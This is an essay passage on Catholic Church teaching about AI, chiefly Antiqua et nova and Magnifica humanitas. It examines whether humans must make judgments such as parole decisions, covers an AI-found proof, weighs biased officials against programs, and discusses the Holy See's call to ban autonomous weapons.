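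AI was one of the subjects of the Academy's plenary session that September. The programme, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Science for Sustainability and Wellbeing in the Anthropocene* (2024), lists Turkson for words of welcome and a twenty-minute talk, "Religion, the sciences and the Anthropocene" (the present age, in which human activity reshapes the whole planet). He was not among the five speakers at that evening's session on AI, who included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Academy required a paper from every speaker, so a written version of his talk may exist, though its title suggests it says little about machines. Francis's prepared greeting, *Address of Pope Francis to the Plenary Assembly of the Pontifical Academy* (2024), thanked Turkson and his colleagues for choosing the topic. The warnings in it about manipulated opinion and elections are the pope's own.

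Misattribution is most likely with the Academy of Social Sciences' seminar on AI, peace and social justice, held on 16–17 October 2025. Turkson gave opening remarks there, as did the law professor Paolo Carozza and Sister Helen Alford, according to the Kellogg Institute at the University of Notre Dame. The institute also reports that "speakers" insisted human beings must always keep final authority over AI. Turkson may well agree, but the institute doesn't attribute that view to anyone by name or quote his remarks.

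### Two senses of "intelligence"

*Antiqua et nova*, the Holy See's 2025 note on AI, distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". Engineers call a system intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it produces them. A machine passes the Turing test, for example, if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. Human intelligence, by contrast, is a faculty of the whole person and involves the body, the emotions, relationships with others and a desire for truth. The note also uses Thomas Aquinas's distinction between *ratio*, which is step-by-step reasoning, and *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth from which reasoning starts.

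Suppose a nurse and a program both read a chart and conclude that the patient is dying. In the functional sense, they have done equally well. But the nurse has sat with her own dying father, and she draws on that experience when she decides what to tell the family.

The note concludes that AI can perform tasks but lacks "the ability to think". Tornielli (2025) makes the point more bluntly in *AI*, an editorial in the Vatican newspaper, calling AI "not capable of thinking". Elsewhere the note says only that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. That limit may not hold in five years, so a rule about who should judge needs another basis. Leo XIV's *Magnifica humanitas* suggests one by holding that human conscience and freedom must guide technology, whatever the technology can do.

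### Who answers for the judgment?

*Antiqua et nova* also contains the materials for an argument that does not depend on whether machines think. They lie scattered over several paragraphs, and the first two steps below are implicit:

1. To judge a person, for example by refusing parole, is to do something to that person, who may ask for an account of it.
2. So the judge must be someone who can answer for the judgment.
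3. A machine cannot answer for anything.
4. So a person must decide.

For step 3, the note says that only a human being is a moral agent, one who "exercises freedom in his or her decisions and accepts their consequences". It also quotes the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine".

If judgments need someone to answer for them and machines cannot, then a person must answer for each decision, but it does not yet follow that a person must make each one. A bank's directors could answer for a program that handles 40,000 loan applications, just as a carmaker answers for its brakes. The note appears to allow this, since it says that people who rely on AI for a task are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated", which implies that they can delegate it.

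The missing premise is in the note's discussion of social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour, characteristics or history. The discussion quotes Francis's warning against letting algorithms exclude "compassion, mercy, forgiveness". Showing mercy means choosing not to apply a rule one is entitled to apply. Programmers can tell a system to make exceptions, but the exception then becomes one more rule. A parole officer who gives a man a second chance considers him as an individual and takes the risk on herself. A person therefore has to make any judgment that ought to leave room for mercy, such as a decision about parole, the custody of a child or expulsion from school. This hardly applies to a parking fine, and people will disagree about loans.

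A signature is not enough either. Suppose the officer approves all 200 recommendations a program gives her in one day, spending two minutes on each. She will have to answer for the results, but she has not judged anybody. She may not even be able to give a prisoner a reason, because it is hard to see how a system that uses very deep neural networks reached its result, as the note observes. To answer for a judgment in the sense of step 2, she needs time to study the file, reasons she can explain, and the power to reject the program's recommendation.

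### Machines that prove theorems

In November 2026 an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that Lean, a program that checks proofs, has certified the proof and that human experts have understood it.

This result fits poorly with the claim in *Antiqua et nova* that most current AI systems "rely on statistical inference rather than logical deduction". That may describe how engineers train a model, but it is a poor guide to what the model can produce, since a proof is a deduction. A defender of the note can answer that finding a proof is still not thinking in the full sense, because the system has no desire for truth and takes no delight in finding it. That may be true, but if a machine can do mathematics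 of this difficulty without thinking, it may also be able to weigh evidence and compare precedents without thinking, and judges spend much of their working day doing both.

The argument that people must judge because machines can't do the intellectual work is therefore bad, or soon will be. This does not affect the argument from responsibility. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, whoever found it, but no program can confirm in the same way that a prisoner did not deserve another chance. Even if the refusal was right, he can still ask who refused him and why, and skill at mathematics does not give a machine a duty to answer him.

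The Holy See has its own reasons to prefer this version. The note warns against valuing people for the work they can do, because dignity remains intact in an unconscious person or a sick old man. If people's authority to judge depended on being cleverer than machines, it would shrink each time a machine proved a new theorem, and people who reason badly would always have had less of it.

A sceptic can still object to step 3. Companies are not human either, yet courts hold them liable, and a legislature could require an AI system to carry insurance and state its reasons. The usual reply is that a company answers through its people, who can apologize, resign or go to prison, whereas an AI system's insurance would pay compensation without anyone admitting fault. That seems right for present machines and law. The note goes further, holding that only a human person can ever be morally responsible.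 Readers who do not share its view of the soul can accept step 3 for now, but they should be willing to reconsider it.

### The biased official

Suppose a town's housing officer turns down applicants with foreign names twice as often as others with the same income. The town tests a program on 10,000 old files and finds no such gap in its decisions. Insisting on a human decision here seems to preserve the officer's power at the expense of the applicants whose dignity it was meant to protect. *Antiqua et nova* grants that AI could help organizations counter discrimination.

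The note replies, again in Francis's words, that data on people's past behaviour can be "contaminated by societal prejudices". A program that learned from this officer's decisions would learn his prejudice. But whether this reply applies depends on the facts, which the town has checked in this case.

The town would do better to use both, running the program alongside the officer and making him explain in writing every refusal where the program would have said yes. Within a few months the comparison will reveal any pattern of bias, and his manager can act on it. A person still answers for each decision. But some officers will write plausible reasons for prejudiced refusals, and families will lose flats that the program would have given them.

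Where a wrong decision is easy to reverse, that drawback is hard to justify. The town might do better to let the program decide and have a person hear appeals, with real power to overturn the result. This is consistent with the argument from responsibility, provided the town takes responsibility for the program's decisions. Where a wrong decision is hard to undo, the case for a human judge is stronger, but a prejudiced judge can also do more harm. The argument does not show that people judge more fairly than machines, and its defenders should not claim that it does.

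### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, are the hardest case because no one can appeal against being killed. Turkson has made no known statement about them. In 2019, at a seminar that had warfare on its agenda, he named peace among the things digital technology could upset. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development also worked on disarmament while he was prefect. It lists two events on nuclear weapons in 2020, one on "integral disarmament" in March 2021 and one on new technologies that December. The event titles show what the department discussed under him, but not his own view of autonomous weapons.

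In March 2024 the Holy See's observer at the United Nations in Geneva, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, stressed that human beings must stay in control of decisions (Merlo, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024). On 26 August he told a UN expert group that states urgently needed a legally binding instrument and, until they had one, an immediate moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons (Catholic News World, *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I*, 2024). *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (Catholic News Agency, 2024) connects his statement with Francis's rule that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

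States have not adopted the moratorium on AI weapons development that the Holy See has called for. When the Holy See repeated its call in February 2026, the United States was rapidly adopting a policy of AI acceleration that includes autonomous weapons, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

Three months later Leo XIV took up the subject in *Magnifica humanitas*. *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) quotes him as writing that the decision to use lethal force "cannot be delegated to opaque or automated ..." and must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Because Leo rejects automated processes as well as opaque ones, he would not accept leaving the decision to an automated weapon even if engineers understood it completely. An officer who taps "approve"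 every twenty seconds would not be exercising "effective" control.

The case is harder to classify when a commander sends out a drone to attack any tank it finds in a ten-kilometre square during the next hour. She has decided to use lethal force, but the drone selects which crew dies. Francis's rule forbids the weapon because the machine chooses whom to kill. Leo's wording is slightly less strict, since "the decision to use lethal force" could mean the commander's order. A government that wants such drones will notice the difference, though Leo probably did not intend to loosen the rule, and Human Rights Watch presents his words as building on the Church's long-held position.

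The Holy See gives two kinds of reason against autonomous weapons. The first is about responsibility. The Holy See Mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* says these weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects". The second is about consequences. *Antiqua et nova* says they make war easier to wage, when it should be a last resort, and could set off an arms race. According to Human Rights Watch, both popes also hold that handing lethal decisions to algorithms insulates politicians and military leaders from the moral weight of what they do.

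That last point is hard to reconcile with the note's statement that people stay responsible for the power they delegate. Both can be true only if the commander remains responsible for what the drone does but no longer feels responsible. Francis observed something like this in remote-controlled weapons, which he said had led to "a lessened perception of the devastation". But remote-controlled drones have human pilots, so keeping a person in the decision does not prevent the numbness. This reason therefore counts against much modern weaponry, not just autonomous weapons.

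Killing by an autonomous weapon is different because nobody considers whether the particular person should die. The weapon fires because he matches a pattern. A soldier who sees an enemy reach for a bandage can hold fire even where the law would allow the shot. Parole decisions require the same room for mercy, though less is at stake in them.

Soldiers also shoot out of fear and revenge. Suppose trials showed that an autonomous weapon kills 40 civilians where infantry would kill 60. Francis said "ever", which allows no exceptions, so the figures could not change his answer, and a critic will say that twenty more civilians died for a principle. The Holy See could reply that the figures come from armies with a stake in the results, or that cheap and accurate weapons will lead to more wars and so more deaths overall, even if each attack kills fewer people. Both replies are reasonable, but they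 are predictions, which can't support an absolute ban.

The ban has to rest on the claim that letting a machine choose a human death is a wrong in itself, in addition to the death. Many people think about torture this way and would forbid it even where it might save lives. This view of weapons is not limited to Catholics. Human Rights Watch notes that Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups joined a 2023 statement calling for urgent action. The claim also does not cover every autonomous weapon. Francis's rule does not forbid a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles on its own, because that system does not choose to take a human life.
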